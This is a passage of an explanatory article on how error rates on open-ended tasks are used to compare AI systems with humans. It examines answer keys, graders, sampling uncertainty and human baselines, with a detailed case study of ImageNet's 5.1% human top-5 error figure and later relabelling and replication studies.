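# Measuring How Far AI Is from Human Level with Error Rates on Open-Ended Tasks

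## What an error rate on an open-ended task consists of

An error rate is the share of test items answered wrongly under a stated scoring rule. AI researchers use error rates to describe how well a system recognises objects, answers questions or does other work that has right and wrong answers, and they often compare the system's error rate with that of people on the same items. If a system gets 6% of items wrong and people get 5% wrong, some people will describe the system as close to human level on that task.

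Comparing AI and human error rates is straightforward when every item has one undisputed answer, as a sum does. It is harder on open-ended tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, where the person or system produces the answer or picks it from a very large set, so several answers may be acceptable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "open-ended" a little more narrowly, for evaluations with many possible correct responses, typically where objective grading criteria are hard to define. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

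Researchers compare error rates with human performance because an error rate has no natural scale. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observes that a model's test score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. A human score gives readers another reference point for judging whether a model's score is strong or poor. The practice developed alongside the shared test set, which Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, date to the 1980s. When Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, collected published results on vision, speech, games and language, they tagged some problems by whether the most capable humans could do them. They called human performance "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with". That familiarity makes the figure useful to outsiders, but it can also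 lead them to read "human level" as a claim about people in general and a whole ability, when the figure describes particular people and particular items.

### Four choices and one photograph

In an invented example, an evaluator presents a photograph of a duck on a pond and asks what it shows. A machine answers "bird" and a person answers "duck". Other people might have said "animal" or "mallard". All four answers are true. Which of them count as errors depends on the items, answer key, grader and human baseline that the test's builder chooses.

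The answer key is the set of answers accepted as correct for each item. Under single-label scoring the key holds exactly one answer per item, and under multi-label scoring it holds every answer that the evaluator regards as valid. Different keys give different verdicts on the same four words:

| Answer key for the photograph | "animal" | "bird" | "duck" | "mallard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "duck" only | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
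| "duck" or "bird" | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| "mallard" only | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| any true name | right | right | right | right |

Suppose a person labels a photograph "duck" and a machine labels it "bird". If the answer key accepts only "duck", the person is right and the machine is wrong. If it also accepts "bird", both are right. If an ornithologist writes the key and accepts only the species name, both are wrong. A key that accepts any true label is too lenient, because a system could answer "animal" for every photograph of an animal and never be marked wrong. People don't all choose the same word for the same thing, so the wording of the key affects the human error rate as well as the machine's.

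Even with a fixed key, the error rate depends on which items are in the test. Suppose that the machine says "bird" for every duck and makes no other mistakes, and that the key accepts only "duck". On a test of 100 photographs, its error rate is 10% if ten show ducks, 1% if one does, and zero if none do. An error rate is therefore an average over a task distribution, meaning a population of items with their relative frequencies. Readers cannot interpret the rate unless that population is stated.

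Test builders rarely draw items at random from a defined population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models, the AI systems that produce text. It describes the items of any test as, in effect, a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Of the papers reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling for any part of their test, while 55.2% deliberately selected items to cover a range of cases. Deliberate selection can be sensible, but the error rate then reflects the builder's mix of items, which may differ from the mix that people meet in use. Reusing old material has similar effects. The review gives the example of mathematics questions from an exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on those questions would not predict performance on larger numbers.

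The next component is the grader, which is the person, rule or language model that decides whether a free answer matches the answer key. If the key is "duck", a rule that requires an exact match rejects "a duck", "ducks" and "wild duck", all of which a human grader would accept. A language model might accept or reject "bird", depending on its instructions. Of the papers from 2018 to 2024 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, 17.1% used a language model as grader and 13.0% used human ratings.

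Language models have since become common graders because they can handle varied wording at low cost, but they also introduce errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the position of an answer among these errors, and adds that most evaluation pipelines either treat the grader's verdicts as the truth or correct them by rules of thumb. In its guidance, the International Network asks evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that the decision to automate can lead evaluators to favour abilities that are easy to score by machine.

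The last component is the human baseline, which is the error rate of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. Passers-by will mostly call the bird a duck, while birdwatchers may write "mallard". If the key holds only "duck" and the grader requires an exact match, the birdwatchers will get a higher error rate than the passers-by because they know the species. The baseline would also change if the evaluator gave people a list of permitted names, let them practise or gave them more time.

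*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, therefore calls for evaluators to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their test conditions and resources, and any differences between their test and the machine's. These requirements apply equally to tests in other fields, such as one that uses photographs of ducks. Many tests have no human result to describe. Only 32.4% of the papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues included a comparison with human performance.

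Comparing a machine with humans also requires a way to summarize many people's scores. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo considers it misleading to use the human average as the threshold for "human-level performance", and prefers to report a machine's score as a percentile of human scores. His objection seems right where people differ a lot. A few very poor scores can raise a group's average error rate so much that a system with a lower rate than the average still errs more often than many of the group's members.

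### How much the luck of the draw matters

Even with all four choices fixed, a different draw of photographs would have given a somewhat different error rate. Miller handles this by supposing that the items came at random from an unseen larger population of similar items. If a test has n independent items, each marked right or wrong, and the error rate is p, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

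The standard error is how far the measured error rate typically differs from the rate over the whole population because of chance in which items were selected. For an error rate of 5%, it is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 items and about 0.2 points with 10,000. Precision improves with the square root of the number of items, so ten times as many items make the estimate only about three times as precise.

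A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it. For a measured rate of 5% on 1,000 items, that is about 3.6% to 6.4%. The 95% means that if an evaluator drew a fresh set of items many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true error rate over the population. The interval does not account for a faulty answer key or a careless grader, because a fresh draw of items would repeat those faults.

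A system's "true" error rate can mean its rate on the fixed set of questions in a test or its rate across all similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the United States standards institute NIST, makes this distinction for accuracy. Estimates for all similar questions have wider confidence intervals, so two systems can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly across all similar questions. Claims about human level almost always concern the larger group of questions and should use the wider interval.

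Comparing a machine with people involves two uncertain error rates. Suppose a model errs on 5% of 1,000 photographs and people err on 6%. If we treat these as separate samples, the one-point difference has a standard error of about one point. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +3 points, so the data don't show which is better. When the model and people have answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing their scores item by item, because the same items tend to be hard for both and that shared variation cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the standard error here would fall to about 0.7 points, but the 95% interval would still include zero.

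The simple formula can understate the uncertainty when items are not independent, as with ten photographs of the same duck. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, against 0.44 without it. The formula also fails when errors are very rare. A person who makes no mistakes on 200 items gets a standard error of zero, although their true error rate is still uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a common correction for its own intervals, which amounts to adding about two imaginary errors and two imaginary correct answers before calculating the interval. With this correction, the upper end of that person's interval is about 2.3%.

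A human baseline also depends on which people happen to be tested. If the error rate comes from five volunteers, another five would have a different rate, and adding more photographs doesn't remove that uncertainty.

In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating these statistics, includes a re-analysis of one public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

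### What a grader's mistakes do to the figure

More items reduce the luck of the draw, but they do nothing about a grader that errs in a consistent way. Such a grader can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one. Let p be the true error rate, a the chance that a wrong answer passes and b the chance that a right answer fails. The observed error rate q is then

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong and that the grader marks wrong. The second is the share that are right but that the grader still marks wrong. Lee and colleagues give the same relation in terms of accuracy.

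Suppose the true error rate p is 4%, and the grader accepts a = 5% of wrong answers and rejects b = 2% of right ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 400 are wrong, and the grader catches 380 of them. It also rejects 192 of the 9,600 right answers. The measured error rate q is therefore 572 out of 10,000, or 5.7%, and about a third of the recorded errors are correct answers.

The same grader does little harm to the score of a weak system:

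| True error rate | Observed error rate (a = 5%, b = 2%) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 39.2% |
| 20% | 20.6% |
| 4% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0% | 2.0% |

A good system gives mostly right answers, so the grader has many chances to reject a right answer and few to pass a wrong one. As the true error rate approaches zero, the observed rate approaches b, so with this grader a perfect system would still appear to err 2% of the time. Comparisons with people usually attract attention once error rates have become small, and a 2% grading error can then be as large as the whole gap between the system and people.

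An evaluator who knows a and b can reverse the calculation: p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b). In the example this is (5.72% − 2%)/0.93, which gives the true 4%. Lee and colleagues trace the correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. In practice the evaluator has to estimate a and b from a sample of answers that both people and the grader have marked, which adds uncertainty. For a poor grader, which passed 30% of wrong answers and failed 10% of right ones, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 hand-marked answers to narrow the interval to below ten percentage points in one example. Better graders require fewer, but an interval of ten points is far wider than the gaps being measured near human level.

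If the same grader marks both people and machine and treats them alike, its errors shrink the difference between them but don't change their order: the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b, or 0.93 here. But people and machines word their answers differently, and a grader may be stricter with one style than with the other. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system answers correctly 65% of the time, two points more often than the old one. The grader passes 90% of the old version's right answers but only 87% of the new version's, so the new version measures a quarter of a point worse. The same thing could happen to people who write "dukc" or "some sort of duck, I think". *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators justify any use of one shared set of grader corrections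 for different models. The case for checking the grader separately on each party looks at least as strong when one of them is human.

### Three measures of distance from human level

An evaluator can compare a model's error rate, m, with the human error rate, h, in several ways. The difference in percentage points, m − h, is the number of extra mistakes the model makes per hundred items. The ratio, m/h, is how many times as often the model errs as people do. The share of an initial gap that has closed is (s − m)/(s − h), where s is the error rate of an earlier system used as the starting point. This share is 0% when the model's error rate equals s and 100% when it equals h.

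These measures can disagree about which task is farther from human level. Here are two invented tasks:

| Task | Model error | Human error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming photographs | 6% | 5% | 1.0 point | 1.2 |
| Reading house numbers | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8 points | 5 |

Naming photographs is farther from human level when measured by the difference in error rates, but reading house numbers is much farther when measured by the ratio. The share of the gap closed could support either ranking, depending on which earlier system is the starting point. If the earlier system erred on 5% of house numbers, 83% of that gap has closed. For photographs, the share is 96% if the earlier system erred on 30% of them and 80% if it erred on 10%.

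None of the three measures is the single correct one. The difference suits someone who must repair each mistake by hand, because it shows how many extra mistakes there are. The ratio is more informative when both sides are already very good and only the remaining errors matter, but it is unstable when the human error rate is tiny. On 1,000 house numbers, an AI error rate of 1.0% is ten mistakes and a human error rate of 0.2% is two. One more human mistake would cut the ratio from 5 to 3.3. Grading errors can distort the ratio even more. The grader from the table above, applied equally to both sides, would turn 1.0% and 0.2% into about 2.9% and 2.2%, which barely changes the difference but cuts the ratio from 5 to 1.3. If a report gives both error rates and the number of items and people, readers can at least work out whichever measure they need.

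### Contamination and construct validity

All of this arithmetic takes for granted that the system met the items fresh and that the items test what people believe they test.

Contamination occurs when test items or their answers are in a system's training data, or when the system can find them during the test, for instance through a web search. It can lower the error rate without an equal improvement on unseen items. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and the International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk.

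Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability its users think it measures. It depends on what they want to conclude from the score, and *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) begins validation by stating that conclusion explicitly. A low error rate on photographs of common animals may be good evidence of the ability to name animals in such photographs, but weak evidence of general visual ability, let alone intelligence.

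## The 5.1 percent human error rate on ImageNet and the claim of 2015

One of the most quoted human error rates in AI research is 5.1%, for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. It comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), for which one person labeled 1,500 photographs. Early the next year, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a Microsoft Research system with an error rate of 4.94% and described it as the first to surpass human-level performance on the task.

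### The challenge and its top-5 rule

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, arranged by the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Its builders collected the images from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers to check what they showed. From 2010 to 2017 the builders ran a yearly competition on part of the collection. In the classification task, competitors trained a system on about 1.2 million photographs, tuned it on another 50,000, and submitted guesses for 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret.

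The task falls between free naming and multiple choice. The system must pick from a fixed list, but the list has 1,000 entries, and they are not always the words people would use. The organisers chose classes that do not contain one another, so the list cannot include both "bird" and a kind of bird. For the duck on the pond in the earlier example, the list has "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", but neither "duck" nor "bird".

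Each photograph has one recorded label, even if it shows several things on the list. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph and counted an error only when none matched the label. This measure is called the top-5 error. One photograph that He and colleagues discuss is labelled "horse cart" but also contains a minibus, and under the top-5 rule a system can name both without penalty. The rule also makes error rates much lower. Their best single network erred on 21.6% of the validation images with one guess and on 5.7% with five. The human figure of 5.1% is also a top-5 error.

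### Two annotators

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed one test photograph beside the list of classes. Similar classes were next to each other, and each class had 13 example photographs from the training set. The annotator scrolled through the list or searched it by text, then clicked on five classes.

The task was extremely hard for untrained people, who most often went wrong because they did not know that the relevant class existed. The researchers therefore relied mainly on "expert annotators", who had learned many of the 1,000 classes by practising on validation images. The first, A1, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 randomly chosen test images. The average pace was about one image a minute, or about 25 hours in total, although some images were quick and a breed of dog or monkey could take several minutes.

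A1 got 76 of the 1,500 images wrong, or 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the Google network that won the 2014 competition, got 102 of them wrong, or 6.8%. Russakovsky and colleagues treated these as two separate samples and found the difference statistically significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.022. That is the probability of a gap at least this large in A1's favour if the two had the same true error rate. Comparing them image by image, as Miller recommends, makes the evidence somewhat stronger. GoogLeNet alone missed 72 images, A1 alone missed 46 and both missed 30, which gives a 95% interval for A1's advantage of about 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points. So this person, after this much practice, was better than the best system of 2014.

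The second annotator, A2, practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 31 wrong, or 12.0%. GoogLeNet got 5.8% of the same images wrong. Almost half of A2's errors came from failing to spot the right class in the list. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that people need significant training to be competitive on this test. That seems likely, although two people are too few to separate the effect of practice from differences in talent or patience. If A2 had been the only annotator, the published human error rate on ImageNet would have been 12%, and GoogLeNet's would already have been much lower.

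A1 and A2 both labeled the same 204 images. Both were right on 174, only A1 on 19, only A2 on 6, and neither on 5. From the 5 images that both got wrong, Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the error rate of an "optimistic" human annotator, who counts as right whenever at least one of the two was right. That rate is 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images. They took this as a hint that people make different mistakes, so a group might do better than any of its members.

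However, the 2.4% is a weak basis for comparison. Two annotators with five guesses each can name up to ten classes, while GoogLeNet had only five guesses. A real pair would have to agree on five guesses without knowing which of them was right. The estimate is also based on only five errors. With the correction for rare errors described earlier, its 95% interval is about 1% to 6%.

Andrej Karpathy, who co-wrote the paper, says on his website that people sometimes jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet" because he competed against an early network on the task. He also wrote the labelling interface, and on its public version he states that "our best annotators" reach about 5.1% after a lot of training, but the paper reports that rate for only one person.

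### What the person and the network got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors of A1 and GoogLeNet by hand and sorted them by cause. The main groups were:

| Cause of error | A1 (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Several listed objects in one image | 12 | 24 |
| Similar classes, such as breeds of dog | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the class was on the list | 18 | – |
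| Too few example photographs of the class | 4 | – |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photographic filter | 0 | 13 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

The largest group of human errors comes from confusing similar classes. The list includes some 120 breeds of dog, more than most people can name. Together with the errors A1 made by not knowing that a class was available, this group accounts for 46 of the 76 errors. Without them, A1's error rate would have been 2.0%. These errors have little to do with eyesight, since an expert on dogs would have avoided some of them and longer practice with the list would have prevented others, as Russakovsky and colleagues expected.

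Forty-one of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, image filters or abstract depictions, while the researchers attributed none of A1's errors to these causes. A person who sees a few feathers near someone's hand can work out that the hand is holding a quill. The error totals were similar, but the network was better at identifying dog breeds and the person was better at recognising what was in unusual pictures. A test with fewer dogs and more paintings would have favoured the person.

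Some of the errors counted against both the human and the model came from the labels. Each image has only one recorded label, even if it shows several objects from the category list, and five guesses don't always include that label. Russakovsky and colleagues also judged about 5 of the 1,500 recorded labels to be wrong, which adds roughly 0.3 percentage points to both error rates.

### The claim of 2015

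The system that He and colleagues presented in February 2015 combined six neural networks. Its error rate of 4.94% on the full test set was clearly an improvement over earlier systems, including GoogLeNet at 6.66%, but the comparison with people is much less certain.

By the formula given earlier, the standard error of A1's rate is √(0.051 × 0.949/1,500), or 0.57 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The system's rate of 4.94% is near the middle of that interval. The system labelled 100,000 images, so its interval is narrow, about 4.8% to 5.1%, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the human rate. If A1 had labelled just two more images correctly, A1's error rate would have been 4.93%, slightly lower than the system's.

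The wrong labels that Russakovsky and colleagues found account for about 0.3 points of the error rate, roughly twice the announced margin of 0.16 points. A1 would have had to label about 72,000 images to reduce the uncertainty in A1's rate to plus or minus 0.16 points, which would take 1,200 hours at a minute per image. These figures concern only one person's error rate on images of this kind, and the rates of A1 and A2 differed by almost seven points.

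The networks and A1 also worked under different conditions. The networks were trained on more than a thousand photographs per class, while A1 had 13 examples per class on the screen and some practice. The 4.94% came from six networks whose outputs He and colleagues combined. Their best single network erred on 5.71% of the validation images, slightly worse than A1's rate. Combining networks is legitimate, and unlike the "optimistic" human estimate it does not use the right answers to choose between guesses, but a fair comparison might have combined the answers of six people too.

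He and colleagues gave readers most of the information needed to see this. Their paper describes the annotator's practice, the 13 example images and the sample of 1,500. They also explicitly warned that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general", and wrote that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases that are trivial for people. Their system made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 classes but missed 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights.

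The paper's title nevertheless includes "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", and the text alternates between surpassing "the reported human-level performance" and "surpassing humans". The first phrase is accurate as a comparison of two published numbers, but the second would need evidence about more than one human. A cautious statement in 2015 would have been that the system did about as well as one practised annotator. That was still remarkable, given that the best entry in the 2010 competition had an error rate of 28.2%.

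### Whether "human accuracy" is a thing to be measured

A larger sample would answer the statistical complaint, but Hardt and Recht have a more basic objection to the construct, the property that a test is supposed to measure. If the construct does not make sense, a good procedure cannot fix that. They think many machine learning researchers assume that "human accuracy" exists unambiguously, and then treat the result of any ad hoc test on some group of people as its value.

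Hardt and Recht cite several measurements of human error, which gave different rates. In a 1991 paper on handwritten digits, Bromley and Säckinger reported error rates of 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37% from three human experiments on the same dataset. For ImageNet, Hardt and Recht cite the two annotators' error rates of 5.1% and 12%, as well as a later paper. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* tested five trained people and found that only models from 2020 matched the best of them.

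They add that a comparison with people assumes that the task is the right one. Their example is the use of statistical models in American courts to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial. Defendants often miss court because they lack transport or childcare, and a court could deal with those causes directly. Asking only whether the model or the judge predicts better leaves out that option.

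This criticism seems right if "human accuracy" is meant as a single property of people in general. People's error rates on ImageNet differ by a factor of two or more depending on who they are and how long they have practised, and the task does not determine how much practice should count as the human standard.

The objection is weaker against a comparison with a trained individual, as long as the evaluator describes that person. An evaluator can say that GoogLeNet makes more errors than someone who has practised on 500 images and can look at 13 examples of each class. This claim does not depend on any general human accuracy, but it also does not justify saying that GoogLeNet is "worse than humans". Another researcher could repeat the test with someone else who had the same preparation. The comparison is also useful to anyone considering replacing a trained labeller with a machine.

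The choice of person matters more when the machine's error rate is close to the human one. On the handwritten digits, a system with a 10% error rate would have been worse than people by all three figures, and one with 0.5% would have been better. A system at 2% would have been better than people in two of the experiments and worse in the third. The 2015 result was close enough to the 5.1% human figure that the choice of person could decide whether the machine did better.

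### A range in place of one figure

An evaluator can report results for several people if no single person can stand for everyone. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on AI progress, did this in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), written mainly by Rick Korzekwa. Five people without special training tried the task on Karpathy's public interface, and their top-5 error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. AI Impacts used the median as the beginner level and A1's 5.1% as the trained level, then looked up when machines passed each.

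With A2 and GoogLeNet added from the paper by Russakovsky and colleagues, the people and machines line up as follows:

| Person or system | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Best competition entry of 2010 | 28.2% |
| Least accurate of the five untrained people | 26% |
| Median of the five untrained people | 19% |
| AlexNet, the 2012 winner | 15.3% |
| A2, after practice on 100 images | 12.0% |
| Most accurate of the five untrained people | 11% |
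| GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner | 6.7% |
| A1, after practice on 500 images | 5.1% |
| ResNet, a later network by He and colleagues (2015) | 4.5% |

By this reckoning, machines took at least 14 years to reach the beginner level, counting from an early image classifier of 1998, and then three more years, from 2012 to 2015, to reach the trained level. The range is more informative than a yes or no about human level because it shows that by 2012 a system could beat a typical newcomer but was still far behind someone who had practiced the task.

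Both ends of the range are rough. The five untrained people were the researchers and a few friends, not a random sample. They had no time limit, and each stopped when they lost patience. One of them did slightly better than A2, who had practised. At the top, AI Impacts notes that nobody sorts ImageNet photographs competitively, so we don't know how well a talented and highly trained person would do. AI Impacts nevertheless says that AI reached the "superhuman level" when it passed A1's rate in 2015, a label that depends heavily on A1's result. ResNet's 4.5% is also within the interval around A1's rate.

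This imprecision has only a limited effect on dating progress, though. The best error rates in the table fell by about two points between 2014 and 2015, so an uncertainty of one point in A1's rate moves the crossing date by about half a year. The rate is too uncertain to establish whether machines or humans were ahead in February 2015, but it can still be good enough to show that machines passed most of this human range within a few years.

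### Who counts as the human in newer evaluations

The 5.1% figure was still being used in 2025 without a description of how it was measured. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations in a standard form, includes a sample card for ImageNet. The card states that human performance "establishes ceiling: 94.9% top-5 accuracy", which is A1's 5.1% error rate expressed as accuracy. It doesn't mention that the result came from one person, and it calls the number a ceiling even though better results had been reported for AI systems about ten years earlier.

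Current reports on language models have similar gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Wei and colleagues' 2025 position paper on rigour in human baselines for the point that developers may claim scores "above human average" without making clear what level of human expertise they mean. Under the standard, developers should explain how they got people to perform at their best, in addition to giving the details about participants and test conditions mentioned earlier. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer and explain another point of comparison.

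The ImageNet experiment would do fairly well by these requirements, though it came more than ten years before them. Russakovsky and colleagues reported the number of annotators, their practice, the interface, the pace and the sample sizes. They did not explain how they chose the two annotators or what each knew about animals and objects, which matters because 28 of the 76 errors concern similar classes.

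Only a small check has measured how far developers comply with the standard. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write the standard, graded the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 reporting criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report. The best result on a single test was 11 of 20 criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These counts cover every kind of detail, not just human baselines. The three companies were among the more open at the time, and reporting may have changed since.

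The reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory problems. The first two gave human scores for it. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but could not judge how capable the model was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

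Their own addition shows why the standard includes a question about differences between the two tests. On the virology test, the experts had to select every correct answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had only to pick one. Reed and colleagues disclose this under their chart. The format can have a large effect on scores. For example, o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to find them all. Comparing the model's score on the easier version with the experts' score on the harder one therefore makes the model look better than it should, and without the note readers would have had no reason to suspect this.

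The quality of human baselines is even harder to judge across AI research more broadly. When Bean and colleagues counted the papers with a human baseline, they recorded only whether a paper presented one, so a baseline from a single friend of the researchers would have counted the same as one from a large panel of specialists.

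## Measuring people and models on ImageNet again, with better labels and new images

The human error rate of 5.1% came from one person and an answer key with a single label per photograph. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers collected new photographs, wrote a fuller answer key and tested five people. The people did about equally well on the old and new photographs, while every model did worse on the new ones. Whether people or models came out ahead also depended on the share of photographs that showed animals.

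### New photographs, collected the old way

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models' scores would hold on photographs nobody had used before. The researchers built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure. They searched Flickr, as ImageNet's builders had, and kept only photographs uploaded in a similar period, because cars and mobile phones have changed since then. Workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each saw a grid of 48 photographs with the definition of one class and selected those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each photograph.

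A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it, a rough measure of how easily people see the class in the picture. Recht and colleagues mixed photographs from the original validation set into the grids to estimate this frequency for the old images too. For each class, they drew ten new photographs with selection frequencies similar to those of the old ones, and removed wrong images by hand. The resulting 10,000 photographs had an average selection frequency of 73%, compared with 71% for the old set.

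Every model did worse on the new photographs, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points when models had one guess per photograph. The best model's error rate rose from 17% to 28% with one guess and from about 4% to about 10% with five. The best entry in the 2013 yearly competition had an error rate of 11% on the old photographs with five guesses, so the drop was equivalent to roughly five years of progress. With five guesses, the best model's error rate was below the famous human figure of 5.1% on the old photographs, but about twice that figure on the new ones. The person behind the 5.1% never labelled the new photographs, so the second comparison isn't fair, but we also can't assume that the model would have kept its lead.

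### Why the models lost accuracy

Chance is not the explanation. With 10,000 photographs and an error rate of 28%, the 95% interval extends less than one point either way.

Overfitting to the old test set was the more worrying possibility. Researchers had compared models on the same validation images for almost ten years and kept the changes that lowered the error rate. Some of those changes might have helped only on those images. Choosing among models by their test scores can cause this even if no test image is in the training data. If it had happened on a large scale, the newest models should have gained least on the new photographs, because they had been through the most rounds of selection.

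Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Across their models, with accuracy in percent,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that was ten percentage points better than another on the old images was about eleven points better on the new ones. AlexNet, from 2012, lost 12.5 points of accuracy on the new images, and the best model of 2018 lost 10.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop, but their data could not rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

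That left the photographs themselves. Recht and colleagues also assembled two easier versions of the new test set from the same pool of Flickr images:

| How they chose the new photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in error, one guess | Change in error, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old set | 73% | +11.8 points | +8.2 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the photograph | 85% | +3.2 points | +1.2 points |
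| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | −2.1 points | −1.8 points |

All three versions have correct labels, as far as the researchers could tell, and any of them could reasonably be used to test the same 1,000 classes. But the average error rate varies by about 14 points between them. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the convolutional networks (the main type of image model at the time) that came after AlexNet.

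The new photographs in the first row were much harder than the old ones, even though they were chosen to match them in selection frequency. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the difference to the small number of workers who judged each photograph. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of all possible workers would select a clear photograph and 60% would select a mediocre one. Half of the old photographs are clear, but only a fifth of the Flickr candidates are, because nobody has removed the poor ones yet. Ten workers judge an old photograph and ten judge a candidate, and eight select it in each case. The best estimate of the true selection frequency is then 78% for the old photograph but only 69% for the candidate, which is more likely to be a mediocre photograph that eight workers happened to select. Matching the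 two sets on the observed figure of 80% therefore makes the new set harder.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies with 40 workers per photograph and found averages of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. They estimated that this difference accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points that models lost on average, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained.

This makes the models look less fragile, but it does not show which error rate is right. Recht and colleagues point out that neither set was drawn from a precisely defined population. "Photographs of these 1,000 classes on Flickr" does not specify how clear a photograph must be, so ImageNet's standard depended on the habits of the workers its builders hired. Slightly stricter or more lenient workers would have produced different error rates for the same models.

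### An answer key with every valid label

Several of the same researchers next revised the labels. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues collected the first guesses of 72 models on 40,683 photographs, about half from the original validation set and half from the three versions of ImageNetV2. Three of the researchers then marked each of the 182,597 distinct guesses right or wrong, and every guess they marked right became an accepted label for that photograph.

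They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the original photographs. Some of these show several things, such as a desk with a screen and a coffee mug on it. Others fall under overlapping classes. For example, an African elephant with tusks belongs to both "African elephant" and "tusker", ImageNet's class for any animal with visible tusks. A few are unclear, such as a stretch of water that could be a lake or the sea.

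Shankar and colleagues used this key to measure how far off the usual scoring rules were. Compared with multi-label scoring of a single guess, accepting only the recorded label lowered models' measured accuracy by a median of 8.9 points, while top-5 scoring raised it by a median of 7.4 points. For example, ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a model that cannot tell them apart can get every turtle right under top-5 scoring by naming all five. The human error rate of 5.1% also benefited from top-5 scoring.

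The models ranked in much the same order under all three rules, so a researcher who only wants to know which of two models is better could have kept the old key. But the distance from human level depends on the size of the error rates, not just their order.

### Five trained people

The five participants, A to E, were all authors of the paper. Shankar and colleagues explain that they could not easily have persuaded anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and label thousands of photographs.

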